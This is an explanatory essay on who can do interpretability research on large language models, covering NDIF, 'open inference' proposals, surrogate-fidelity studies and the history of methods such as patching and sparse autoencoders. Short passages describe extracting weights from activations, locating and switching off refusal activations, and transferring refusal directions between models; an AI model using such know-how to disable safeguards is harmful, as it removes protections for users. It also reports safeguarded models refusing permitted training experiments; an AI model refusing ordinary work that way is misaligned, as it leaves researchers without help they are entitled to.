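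NDIF isn't always faster than a university cluster. Patching a batch of prompts on the 8-billion-weight model took about a third of a second on a cluster and one second through NDIF, because communication added time. With the 70-billion-weight version of Llama, loading the model took 44 seconds on the cluster and 0.7 seconds through NDIF, while patching took 2 seconds and 2.4 seconds. For researchers whose cluster can't load the model at all, access matters more than speed. Anthropic has an internal system for similar work, called Garçon, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe as more wasteful in one respect, because users can run any code they like and might interfere with one another, so each needs a separate copy of the model.

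The service is free to researchers with an American affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. A web page called Workbench lets people run experiments without writing code. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* reports that more than 100 universities and labs use the service. The available models include Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. Researchers have used NDIF to study how models represent concepts in several languages and how they track what people believe.

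Its largest advertised model is now more than two years old, and bigger open models exist. NRP's *Available Models*, the catalogue of a computing platform that American universities share, includes the Chinese model Kimi, which has 1 trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, Kimi would need 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. The catalogue suggests that universities can find the hardware for models of this size when they pool it, though a service that only returns text can't be used for patching. DeltaAI, one of the machines behind NDIF, has 608 Nvidia processors with 96 gigabytes each, according to NCSA, the Illinois centre that runs it. Nine of them could hold Llama 3.1 405B, but scientists from other fields also want time on the machine.

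All this depends on public money. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for NDIF and leads the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme that gives researchers computing time. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* features NDIF among the pilot's projects. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million to set up a permanent operations centre. Future funding is still uncertain. The current award for ACCESS, the programme through which academics apply for time on national machines, ends in 2027, and NSF funded 19% of proposals in 2025, down from 26% a year earlier. Sharing hasn't made access much more equal either. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up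 about 71% of the users of these national machines.

### Could outsiders study a closed model the same way?

NDIF's users never hold the weights of the models they study, so in principle a company could put a closed model behind the same software. *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, a March 2025 paper for the US government's AI Action Plan, proposed this. Bau wrote it with Tom McGrath (chief scientist at Goodfire), Sarah Schwettmann (Transluce) and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT).

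Bau and colleagues call the arrangement "open inference" (inference means running a trained model). The company keeps its training methods and weights secret. Outsiders send in experiments, which run next to the model and can read or change any step of its calculation. The company can monitor what outsiders do and limit how much they download. Bau and colleagues asked the government to fund projects such as NDIF, set aside computers for interpretability, and have its standards agency convene a group to write the technical rules.

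Bau and colleagues argued mostly on business grounds. They compared closed AI companies to AOL, which about 25 years earlier had controlled internet access for millions of users and was worth $350 billion. AOL assumed that whoever controlled access would dominate the internet, but it lost out to companies such as Google, which made the open web's contents easier to find and understand. Bau and colleagues expected the same to happen in AI, with the profits going to whoever could explain what the models have learned. They also warned that American secrecy was helping China. OpenAI had the better reasoning models, but researchers who wanted to look inside one were studying DeepSeek R1, because its Chinese developer had released the weights.

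The AOL comparison is weaker than it looks, because AOL sold access to a web that other people were building and that it couldn't have closed. An AI company built the model it is keeping closed, at great expense. Keeping it closed may still be a mistake, but AOL's decline isn't evidence of that. The point about DeepSeek was stronger, and OpenAI has since partly addressed it in a different way, by releasing the weights of the gpt-oss models.

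Companies have an obvious security objection, which is that anyone who can read enough activations can work out the weights. Much of what a layer does is to multiply a list of n numbers by a grid of weights, W. An outsider who sees both the inputs and the outputs of that step needs only n sufficiently different examples. With the inputs as the columns of a grid X and the outputs as the columns of Y,

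W = YX⁻¹

so hiding the weights isn't enough by itself. Bau had answered this in the 2024 memo on NDIF. However thieves obtain the weights, they still have to get them out of the building, and ordinary experiments return very little data. The host can therefore set a low limit on downloads. Suppose all users together could take out 5 gigabytes a day. Copying a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would use up the whole allowance for 162 days, and someone would notice. Bau's own estimate is many months or years.

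That is a good answer to the theft of weights, at least for very large models, but companies have other things to protect. Experiments on a model's internals would reveal details of its design, which a competitor could use without copying the weights. Outsiders could also search for the activations that make a model refuse dangerous requests and switch them off. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of transparency could help people exploit a model's weaknesses. Monitoring would catch some of this, and a company could restrict access to researchers it had vetted, but the scheme would then be much less open than the internet it is compared to.

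No owner of a closed model is known to have adopted the proposal. In 2026 NDIF still described ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as services that let users see only inputs and outputs. The closest arrangement is OpenAI's agreements from November 2026, which can include copies of the weights. Four organisations signed, including Goodfire and Transluce, where two of the proposal's authors work. But these agreements are private contracts, not a common standard that any university could use.

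### What companies give away

University researchers mostly work with the models that companies choose to release. Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, calls open models a lifeline for academic research but worries about how long companies will keep releasing them (*Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, 2026). Volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but someone has to pay for the hardware and electricity needed to train a model. If some open models were trained on the outputs of closed ones, as closed developers allege, then the closed companies' customers are partly paying for those open models.

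The supply of open models is also shifting towards China. Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in November 2026, was its first open-weight model since Llama 4, according to DeepInfra, a company that hosts such models. It has 30 billion weights, while the Llama model that NDIF hosts has 405 billion. The largest American model in NRP's catalogue, a version of gpt-oss, has 120 billion weights, and the catalogue also includes Chinese models with 397 billion, 744 billion and 1 trillion. A university group that wants to study a very large recent model will probably have to study a Chinese one, and will depend on Chinese companies, and perhaps on Chinese industrial policy, for the next one.

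Companies also release finished interpretability tools, and running an autoencoder takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train one. A student can download one of Google DeepMind's autoencoders for its open Gemma models and start looking at features the same afternoon. In May 2025 Anthropic released code for tracing circuits in small open models, including one with 2 billion weights, so outsiders can draw the kind of graph that Anthropic drew for the Dallas question. But the company has already decided which models and layers to cover and which method to use. Many university projects now depend on sparse autoencoders, and both companies have since turned to other methods for much of their own work.

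Most open-weight models come without their training data, which Anthropic's staff needed to explain Claude's Russian answers. A few models are fully open. EleutherAI published its Pythia models with their training data and copies of the weights saved throughout training, and the Allen Institute for AI does much the same with OLMo, whose largest version has 32 billion weights. A professor can do everything with these models that Anthropic did in the Russian case.

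A professor can even retrain the smaller open models. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how fast university hardware could retrain several models, after testing thousands of combinations of settings to find the fastest. The times below are in days, for four GPUs of each kind.

| Model | A6000 (48 GB) | A100 (80 GB) | H100 (80 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 26 | 12 | 6 |
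| Pythia, 1 billion | 40 | 18 | 8 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 150 | 71 | 31 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 819 | 170 | 69 |

A group with four A100s could train the 1-billion-weight model twice in 36 days, leaving a chosen set of documents out of the second run, and then look for circuits that had failed to form. Very few outsiders could do that with a frontier model at any price. Above about 3 billion weights, training takes too long for a student who has a thesis to finish. Findings on such small models also may not carry over to the ones that companies sell.

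### Outside access in 2026

Universities never had the activations of closed frontier models, but until recently they could buy the same models that everyone else used. That became less certain in June 2026, when Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government, released Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing. The programme is for organisations whose software is so widely used that an attack on it could be catastrophic. University interpretability groups and most safety charities don't fit that description. For part of that month, the strongest models weren't on sale to the public.

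The public got Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, and these sometimes interfered with research. Some researchers reported refusals when they asked for help with training experiments, even on toy models. Others spent a day on interpretability work with GPT-2 and Pythia and had no trouble. Specialist evaluators sometimes get access with fewer safeguards. Before release, OpenAI let METR test a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for evaluators to have this kind of access, but doesn't extend it to professors doing their own research.

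Restricted access to closed models harms interpretability research indirectly. A model that returns only text was never much use for patching, but researchers need a closed model's answers to check whether it behaves like the open one they are studying. They also increasingly use AI models to write code and run experiments. If company staff have a stronger assistant than anyone outside, they will run more experiments per week, regardless of GPU prices.

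Academics have a few official ways to get access. *After the Award* (2026) counted ten public programmes in September 2026 that offered academic or non-profit researchers frontier models or computing power for AI. The companies that build the models ran six of the ten. A research group that wins a place may still be unable to use it, because its university can't clear the account or because the group can't use the account with the data it needs to study. The programme can still count either case as access granted.

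## Do findings on open models hold for closed ones?

A university group that patches activations in Llama usually hopes to learn about closed models such as Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini as well as Llama. An open model that stands in for a closed one is called a "surrogate". If findings carry over, a professor with an open model and time on a shared computer such as NDIF can do much of the work that seems to need a company, and closed weights are mostly an inconvenience. If they don't, the professor's work is still science, but its findings are only about Llama.

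Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat it as established that findings on open models carry over to closed ones, and base a policy proposal on this. They want governments to make every frontier developer release an "analog", a small open model with 0.5% to 5% of the original's weights, trained on the same data and then on the original's outputs. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost about $93,000. But the steering experiments they rely on transferred steering directions only between models with at most 8 billion weights, and none tested transfer to a frontier model, which is the case the policy concerns.

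### The same answer for the same reasons?

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tried to measure how well one model stands in for another. They work at Meta, which develops Llama. Their main test used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 questions that each come with a short passage, and the models had to answer "true" or "false". For each prompt x, they computed the model's log-odds:

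ℓ(x) = log P(true | x) − log P(false | x)

If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.8 and "false" a probability of 0.1, the log-odds of "true" over "false" are log 8, or about 2.1. Outsiders can compute this for some closed models, because the developers report the probabilities of the most likely next tokens.

The researchers then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and ran the model again. The change in log-odds is the attribution of sentence i:

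Δℓᵢ(x) = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without sentence i)

If deleting a sentence brings the log-odds down from 2.1 to 0, its attribution is 2.1, and the answer depended heavily on it. A negative attribution means that the sentence was pushing the model towards "false". With S for the surrogate and T for the target, the two measures of agreement are

prediction fidelity = r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T)

attribution fidelity = r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T)

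where r² is the squared correlation, which is 0 when two sets of numbers have no linear relation and 1 when a straight line takes one exactly to the other.

One study compared eleven models: four sizes of Qwen 2.5, four Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Over all 55 pairs, the median prediction fidelity on BoolQ was 0.72 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.45. For pairs of an open and a closed model, the medians were 0.67 and 0.40. However, three of the six models counted as closed are large Llama models, which the researchers used through an online service because they lacked the computing capacity to run them. So half of the 30 open-to-closed pairs don't include a model whose weights are secret.

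Some of the agreement on attributions is to be expected. Deleting the question, for example, makes every model less likely to give its original answer. When Chlenski and colleagues counted only sentences from the passage, attribution fidelity for open-to-closed pairs was 0.365. This means that a sentence's effect on the open model's answer accounts for a bit more than a third of the variation in its effect on the closed model's. Random variation between runs explains almost none of the rest.

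The study's headline is that models which agree on the answer often disagree about why. The contrast between 0.72 and 0.45 is a poor argument for this, as the researchers' own checks show. Take Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-4o, whose prediction fidelity was 0.66. Their log-odds fall into two clusters, one for questions whose correct answer is "true" and one for "false", and two clusters far apart produce a high correlation whatever happens inside them. Within the clusters, r² was only 0.42 and 0.35. Attributions don't have this problem, because each is a difference between two runs on the same question, so the part that depends on the answer cancels. The medians for all pairs were:

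| Questions included | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| "True", and both models got it right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| "False", and both models got it right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Once the answer is fixed, prediction fidelity measures whether the models are confident about the same questions, and mostly they aren't. Attribution fidelity hardly changes. So the study doesn't show that models agree more on answers than on reasons, but it does show modest agreement on reasons. That agreement was lower on the other three benchmarks. It was 0.15 on WinoGrande, where a model fills a blank in an ambiguous sentence, and about 0.3 on both ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, and RACE, which uses school reading tests. ANLI and RACE needed a version of r²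 for more than two answers. On BoolQ, agreement fell to 0.17 when the researchers deleted single words from the prompts.

An average like this hides cases in which a surrogate works well. Chlenski and colleagues ranked the BoolQ questions by how strongly Qwen 2.5-14B's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. In the top third, the sentence that mattered most to Qwen was also the one that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time, against 47% for the other questions. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question matched GPT-4o's 63% of the time. The ranking is useful because it requires no access to GPT-4o. However, the surrogate explained another model's mistakes, where an auditor would most want help, only when it made the same ones. When a target model got an answer wrong and Qwen got it right, the match in the top third dropped to between 40% and 49%, depending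 on the target.

### Why attention is a poor guide

Open models do look alike by some measures, such as attention, which is how much a model draws on each earlier token. Chlenski and colleagues averaged the attention weights for each sentence and found a median r² of 0.90 between open models. Even the smallest Qwen, whose answers matched those of hardly any other model, attended to the same sentences as the larger Qwen models. But the attention weights in one model explained about 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions.

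Geometry explains most of this. Let z be the list of activations at the end of the network and v the direction that separates "true" from "false". Deleting a sentence changes z by Δz, and the attribution is

Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ ‖v‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between Δz and v. A deletion can move the activations a long way and leave the answer alone, if it moves them at right angles to v. Between open models, the length of Δz agreed well (0.84) and cos θ agreed badly (0.20). Attention weights are never negative, so they can't indicate whether a sentence pushed the answer towards "true" or "false". They do slightly better at predicting the size of the push, explaining 12% to 14% of it for passage sentences. Two models can read the same sentence closely and draw opposite conclusions from it.

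Attention was easy to find fault with, since researchers had doubted it as an explanation for years. Chlenski and colleagues didn't test activation patching, steering or sparse autoencoders, and deleting sentences from a prompt gives no direct evidence about circuits. They also tested only classification, where the answer is one token from a short list, while most people use chatbots to write text or code. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and Claude and GPT-5 are missing because their developers don't give users any probabilities. The study is most useful as a warning against assuming that a surrogate works, but it doesn't show how badly surrogates do for the findings that interpretability researchers care about most.

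### What different models share

More encouraging evidence came from the University of Houston in November 2026. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, took eleven open models from five families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights, and tried to carry findings from each to every other. One finding was the refusal direction, the average activations for 128 harmful requests minus the average for 128 harmless ones. Adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests. To carry it across, they ran both models on the same prompts and fitted a linear map from one set of activations to the other. Then they compared the carried direction with one made in the target itself:

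recovery = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_own − E₀)

where E is the share of harmless requests refused and E₀ is the share with no steering.

A map fitted on ordinary questions gave an average recovery of 54%. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, all unlabeled, raised recovery to 102%, so the imported direction worked as well as the native one. Random directions recovered at most 1%. Model size made little difference, as a direction from a Llama with 1 billion weights reached 101% recovery in one with 70 billion. A map fitted only on school mathematics recovered 2%, which may explain why some earlier attempts failed.

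This is strong evidence that the models represent refusal in corresponding ways. It doesn't help an outsider much with Claude, because fitting the map requires activations from both models, and outsiders can't get Claude's. A university could instead find a direction in an open model, and the company could use a few dozen prompts to check whether that direction works in the closed one.

Different models can also share features. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single sparse autoencoder on four models from different families. It kept 96.6% of the accuracy of separate autoencoders, measured by how much of the activations' variance they could reconstruct, and descriptions of features carried over between models. All four models had only about 1 billion weights. The training also rewarded features that worked for every model, so the result shows that a common set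 of features is possible, but not that each model would develop it independently. The result still bears on the common objection that features found in Llama may not match those in Claude. Separate autoencoders find different features even in the same model, so a failure to match might come from the autoencoders rather than the models.

Models can share information without using it in the same way. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared the activations of open models on 800 reasoning problems. Similarity was 0.875 on a scale from 0 to 1 up to the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 after it. The scale is a bit suspect, because untrained networks scored higher than trained ones. Their causal test is more informative. A correctness probe trained on one model did slightly better than guessing on another,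 but removing the information it relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. Armstrong and colleagues also transferred a correctness direction between models quite successfully, but they used it to score answers and didn't test whether the models relied on it. Their work on refusal is a better precedent because it changed the models' behaviour.

Evidence on circuits is more mixed. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that a circuit found in one model may also appear in a larger one. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for a simple kind of arithmetic were 52% to 82% alike in structure across the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. But *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) describes circuits that differed between architectures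 in models with about 1 billion weights, and warns that if this persists in large models, circuits from Llama 3 70B won't transfer to Claude or GPT-4.

One likely reason is how the models compute attention, which has little to do with their size. Models divide attention among many heads, and in many newer models, groups of heads share part of their calculation to save memory. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) examined six models and found that those with shared calculation had circuits concentrated in one or two heads, while the others had circuits that were more spread out and harder to disrupt. A researcher who wants a good surrogate for a closed model would need to know which design the closed model uses, and developers often don't disclose that.

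### Dallas carried over, but the rabbit mostly didn't

A few researchers have searched open models for circuits that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In August 2025 Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, reported what several teams found after rebuilding Anthropic's method for small open models. Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion weights, answered the Dallas question as Claude had, using the two-step route and the shortcut in parallel. Many other findings also appeared in the small models, though the mechanisms were often less "exciting" than those in Haiku.

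Rhyme was harder to reproduce. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families choose a rhyme by the line break, as Claude did with "rabbit". In the largest model of each family, they could use probes to predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, but in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it almost never did. Those two models instead took the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they needed it.

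The patching figures come from only five pairs of prompts, so 63% is a rough estimate, but the difference between 63% and almost nothing is hard to dismiss. A professor who studied Llama-3.1-70B in place of Claude would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how Claude writes verse. If the professor had used only probes, they would have reached a conclusion that was wrong about Llama but happened to be right about Claude. Picking the largest open model wouldn't have helped, since the one that resembled Claude had less than half as many weights as Llama.

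### Size and reasoning training

Some mechanisms depend on model size. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave five Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", a model must already represent "accountant". The two smallest models, with up to 1.7 billion weights, always chose "a". The 14-billion-weight model usually chose correctly, and its features for "accountant" helped cause it to choose "an". The models with 4 and 8 billion weights often failed but had a weak form of the same mechanism, and they did better when the researchers made the relevant features five times as active. None of the five models planned ahead much in couplets.

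So a small surrogate can lack a mechanism entirely, and a medium-sized one may contain a faint version that researchers would recognise only if they already knew what to look for. Nobody can extrapolate from this to frontier models with much confidence, because the largest model in either study of planning had 70 billion weights.

Training models to reason at length might also create structures that ordinary models lack. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, examined nine pairs of a reasoning model and the base model it came from. They let the base model write, and where the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, they steered the base model towards a type of reasoning step, such as checking a result. This closed about 76% of the gap between the two models' mathematics scores when the reasoning model was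 trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, but only 11% when it was trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones. If so, much of what researchers learn about ordinary open models should hold for reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. But the low figure for imitation could also mean that the steering missed something, and the high figure for reinforcement learning depended on using the reasoning model to decide when to steer. One model in the study had both kinds of training, and the method closed about 20% of its gap. Outsiders usually don't know how much of each kind a closed model had. The result also complicates the proposal for analogs, which would learn partly by imitating the original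 and might learn to produce its answers in a different way.

Long reasoning poses another problem for studies that look at one token of output. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) follows models as they work through a puzzle whose actions have misleading names. Their representations of the actions kept changing for about 7,000 tokens before settling. This happened in several open reasoning models and, slightly more slowly, in a base model, so reasoning training doesn't seem to cause it. A surrogate might match its target early in its reasoning and diverge from it later, and a test on BoolQ would not detect the difference.

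### Running the same analysis on both

Running the same analysis on a closed model and its open surrogate would settle this. The tools exist, since Anthropic's circuit-tracing code runs on open models. The Dallas and rabbit comparisons are a start, but in both cases Anthropic first noticed something in Claude, and other people then looked for it in open models. The case for doing this research in universities depends on the opposite order, in which someone finds a mechanism in an open model and it turns out to be in the closed one too.

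In a fair test, outsiders would use the surrogate to predict in advance which activations should change the closed model's behaviour and by how much. The company would then patch or steer its own model accordingly and publish every result, including failed predictions. Repeating the analysis on two copies of one open model, trained from different random starting points, would help show how much disagreement comes from the method. The company would have little work to do for a single direction such as refusal, because 32 extra prompts were enough for Armstrong and colleagues. No company appears to have published such a test on a frontier model. A university can do the open-model work now, but it needs the company's cooperation, or structured access, to test the closed model.

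## Where have the field's main ideas come from?

University researchers who couldn't test their findings on Claude have several times invented methods that Anthropic uses on Claude, and so have volunteers and a pseudonymous blogger. AI companies have contributed at least as many ideas, but they developed most of them on models so small or so old that almost anyone could have studied them.

### From probes to attribution graphs

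Methods build on earlier methods and researchers change jobs, so crediting a method to universities or companies requires a rule. One workable rule is to find the earliest paper that used the method on neural networks in roughly its present form, and classify that paper by where its lead authors worked when it appeared. Saphra and Wiegreffe instead classify authors by whether they entered the field through the mechanistic community or through the language-processing conferences. Their rule suits a history of the two communities, but it doesn't show who was paying the authors.

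Probing of language models began in universities. In 2016 Allyson Ettinger and two colleagues at the University of Maryland trained simple classifiers to test how much of a sentence's meaning a network's representation captured. Several other groups, mostly at universities, did similar work within about a year.

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace activation patching to two papers from 2020, though people often credit it to Kevin Meng and colleagues at MIT, Northeastern and the Technion, who used it in 2022 to look for where a model stores facts. In one of the 2020 papers, Jesse Vig of Salesforce, a business-software firm, and a group mostly at Harvard studied gender bias in GPT-2. They gave the model a prompt such as "The nurse said that", ran it again with "man" in place of "nurse", and copied the activations of single neurons from the second run into the first to see which ones made "he" more likely.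 In the other, Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts of Stanford and Kyle Richardson of the Allen Institute for AI swapped activations to test whether a network's internal steps matched those of a simple logical procedure.

The logit lens came from a blogger called nostalgebraist, also in 2020. It takes the activations from a middle layer and passes them straight to the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for the next token. Doing this at each layer gives a series of provisional predictions. Researchers still use the method widely, although critics say it leaves out much of what causes the model's output. The blogger used GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had already released, and so didn't need anyone's permission.

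In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI described circuits in an image model. The next year, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. Given the letters ABABA, an induction head locates a B that followed an earlier A and predicts another B. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that tags each letter with the one before it. University researchers had already described single heads that behaved predictably, but Saphra and Wiegreffe consider the analysis of heads working in pairs a real advance.

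A 2025 Anthropic paper led by Emmanuel Ameisen introduced attribution graphs, the kind of graph that traced a model's steps from "Dallas" to "Austin". A year earlier, researchers outside the company had published one component, the "transcoder", which is a second network that stands in for the model's own neurons. Jacob Dunefsky at Yale and Philippe Chlenski at Columbia developed and named it with Neel Nanda, and a group at Fudan University published a similar design. Samuel Marks, then at Northeastern, had also led a project that built circuits out of sparse autoencoder features.

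Sparse autoencoders for language models have two first papers, one by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues and one by Trenton Bricken and colleagues.

| Method | First paper or papers | Lead authors' setting | Model studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Ettinger and colleagues, 2016 | University of Maryland | models that represent sentences |
| Activation patching | Vig and colleagues, 2020; Geiger and colleagues, 2020 | Salesforce and Harvard; Stanford and the Allen Institute | GPT-2; BERT, an open Google model |
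| Logit lens | nostalgebraist, 2020 | independent blogger | GPT-2 |
| Circuits | Olah and colleagues, 2020 | OpenAI | InceptionV1, a public image model from Google |
| Induction heads | Elhage and colleagues, 2021 | Anthropic | models with at most two layers |
| Sparse autoencoders on language models | Cunningham and colleagues, 2023; Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | EleutherAI and MATS; Anthropic | small Pythia models; a one-layer model |
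| Attribution graphs | Ameisen and colleagues, 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model |

AI companies produced three of the seven methods in the table and share credit for a fourth. The count depends on which methods are included. Adding LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used methods for explaining a single prediction, would shift it towards universities, since both came from the University of Washington. But they work by varying a model's inputs, and many people who study circuits consider that a different subject.

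The last column is more informative than the count, because only attribution graphs began on a model that outsiders couldn't get. Other teams rebuilt that method for small open models within months. A student with one GPU could have found induction heads. So the companies' record on ideas is weak evidence that access to frontier models is important, however much that access matters for audits. The record is better evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic hired people with good ideas and gave them time to pursue them.

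### Sparse autoencoders in 2023

Sparse autoencoders grew out of an explanation for neurons that seemed to have several unrelated meanings. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks that stored more concepts than they had neurons, an arrangement they called superposition. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a simple example with two neurons and five concepts. Activations of 0.5 in neuron A and 0 in neuron B represent "dog", while 1 in A and 0.5 in B represent "apple". The drawback is that "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". If large models worked this way, reading neurons one at a time would fail, but a method that found the right combinations of neurons could recover the concepts.

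One candidate method, sparse coding, already existed in neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field, then at Cornell, used it to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. By 2018 language researchers were applying related methods to representations of words. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at Conjecture, a London start-up, reported that a sparse autoencoder could recover known features from artificial data.

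Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs then tried it on real language models. They worked through EleutherAI, the volunteer community, and Cunningham was also in the MATS training program. Sharkey, by then at the non-profit Apollo Research, was a co-author. They used EleutherAI's Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million weights, and posted their paper on 15 September 2023. To score a feature, they had an AI model write a short description of it and then predict from the description where the feature would be active. The autoencoder's features scored higher than both neurons and the directions that standard statistical methods found. They also patched features on sentences in which the model had to work out which of two people received something, and could change the answer by altering less of the network than other methods required.

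Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity* 19 days later. Their model was even smaller, with a single layer of 512 neurons, but they studied it much more thoroughly and split those neurons into more than 4,000 features. A human rater scored the features far higher than the neurons on a scale up to 14. The median neuron got 0, which, as Cammarata explains, meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

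The two groups agreed on the main result, and neither needed much computing power. They weren't entirely independent, since both were responding to a problem that Elhage and colleagues had posed at Anthropic the year before. A few people outside the companies, some with little research experience, developed Anthropic's idea as quickly as Anthropic did, though only Anthropic could then apply it to Claude.

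Anthropic got most of the attention. Astral Codex Ten explained the Anthropic paper to general readers, and Saphra and Wiegreffe credit that paper with setting off a flurry of follow-up work. By March 2025 Cunningham had joined the company. Cunningham and Bricken both co-wrote the study by Lindsey and colleagues that traced the Dallas question.

### The return to single neurons in 2026

Three years later, researchers began to doubt that they had needed sparse autoencoders. Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu and two co-authors posted evidence that they were not needed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* on 30 January 2026, and Cammarata's essay of 15 October 2026 made the argument famous. Arora and Wu were at both Stanford and the non-profit Transluce, and their co-authors were at Transluce.

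They tested whether Llama 3.1 8B makes its verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to this preference, kept the neurons with the largest contributions, and set all the others to their average activation. If m is the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is", then

faithfulness = (m_kept − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

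where m_full comes from the intact model, m_kept from the model with only the selected neurons working normally, and m_none from the model with every neuron set to its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the selected neurons account for the whole preference. About 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000, brought it close to 1. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because researchers had measured the output of each block of neurons after the next multiplication had mixed the neurons together. Circuits measured there were about 100 times as large. Arora and colleagues measured the activations before the mixing. They also estimated each neuron's effect with a more accurate method that took less computation, which another group had developed at the same time. They then repeated the Dallas analysis on Llama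 and found small sets of neurons that mapped a city to its state. Altering those neurons changed the model's answer. The method doesn't require training a second network, which makes it attractive to a university lab with four GPUs.

Cammarata reached a similar view by re-examining evidence that he had helped to publish at OpenAI. In the image model from 2020, a feature for cars had seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, and much of the field took this as proof of superposition. Cammarata now thinks that he and Olah misread it, and he knows of no second published circuit like it. The neuron that responded to cat faces and car fronts detects a V shape, which fox faces also have. Cammarata retrained the image model with design improvements that engineers had since introduced to help deep networks learn, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's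 neurons had been easy to interpret in the original model, but 99% to 100% were in the new version.

Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. His 2023 project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi warned against comparing the two figures directly, because Cammarata had changed the tools and the standard as well as the model. Cammarata's new estimate for GPT-2 XL is about 70%.

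Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given that description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but this was an easy test because the comparison was with random text. Tigges and colleagues place their work in a line of earlier studies of neurons, including some by Arora and Wu.

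Anthropic published its own version on 23 November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fired for two inputs with little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it was adding "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested practical uses on open-weight models. Neurons picked out harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

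Anthropic's posts came 39 days after Cammarata's essay, so the study could equally have been a quick response or already under way. Either way, a university and a non-profit, using an open model, had published a central part of the argument more than eight months before Goodfire or Anthropic. Their work drew much less public notice than an essay by a well-known researcher at a company worth over a billion dollars.

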